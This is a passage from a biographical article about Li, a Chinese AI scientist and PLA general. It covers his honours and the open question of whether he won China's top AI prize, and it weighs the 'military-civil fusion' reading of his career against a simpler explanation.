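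Most of the honours in his profiles are undated, apart from his election to the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999. He is a member of the International Eurasian Academy of Sciences, and in 2016 he chaired a national expert committee on cloud computing. According to the Chinese half of the Hangzhou profile, each of his eleven unnamed state prizes was a second prize or better.

It is uncertain whether Li won the highest award in Chinese AI, the top prize among those the association named after the mathematician Wu Wenjun. The World Robot Conference lists Zhang Bo of Tsinghua as the winner for 2019. Pandaily's *The Highest Award for Chinese AI Science & Technology Announced* names Zheng Nanning for 2022, and Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU academician wins AI sector's highest national honor* (2025) names Xu Zongben for 2024. The remaining years in which Li could have won are 2020, 2021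 and 2023.

South China University of Technology's *Professor Jin Lianwen's Team Won the Second Prize* records that Li attended the tenth awards ceremony as the association's honorary chairman. He could also have won an award. The two Chinese profiles of him that carry dates can't settle this, because both were written before the three years still in question.

### A general at the head of a civilian society

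*Battlefield Singularity*, which Kania wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, provides the framework a foreign analyst would probably use to interpret Li's position. She describes a national strategy of "military-civil fusion", which links the PLA, defence firms, private companies and universities so that each can use the others' advances. She thinks these closer ties could help China apply civilian AI to war faster than the United States. She also expects the PLA to particularly emphasise AI that supports commanders' decisions, which is close to Li's field of command systems.

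Li's career fits this description well. He was a general who led the national AI society, held a part-time post at the PLA's National Defence University and was honorary president of the command and control society. His driving research also seems to have combined military and civilian work, involving a military university's car on the road to Tianjin and a commercial bus maker in Zhengzhou.

Still, these posts show only that he had contacts on both sides, not that he passed any particular technology to the army. A learned society would also be a poor way to do that, since it mainly holds conferences and awards prizes, and what people present there is public anyway. Dai's succession shows that the presidency was not reserved for soldiers. A simpler explanation is that Li was a senior academician in the field, and in China such people quite often work for the armed forces.

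Chinese profiles treat the combination as unremarkable. Hangzhou Dianzi University lists his rank between his doctorate and his academy membership, without comment. The profile with the 2016 interview omits the rank but includes the defence university. In a closing note, the interviewer presents Li as persistent, saying that he decided to return to China after his doctorate in 1983 and took up AI when few people believed in it.

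Li has been quite open about his military tie. At 81, he listed his affiliation in his 2026 article as the Academy of Systems Engineering at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institution.
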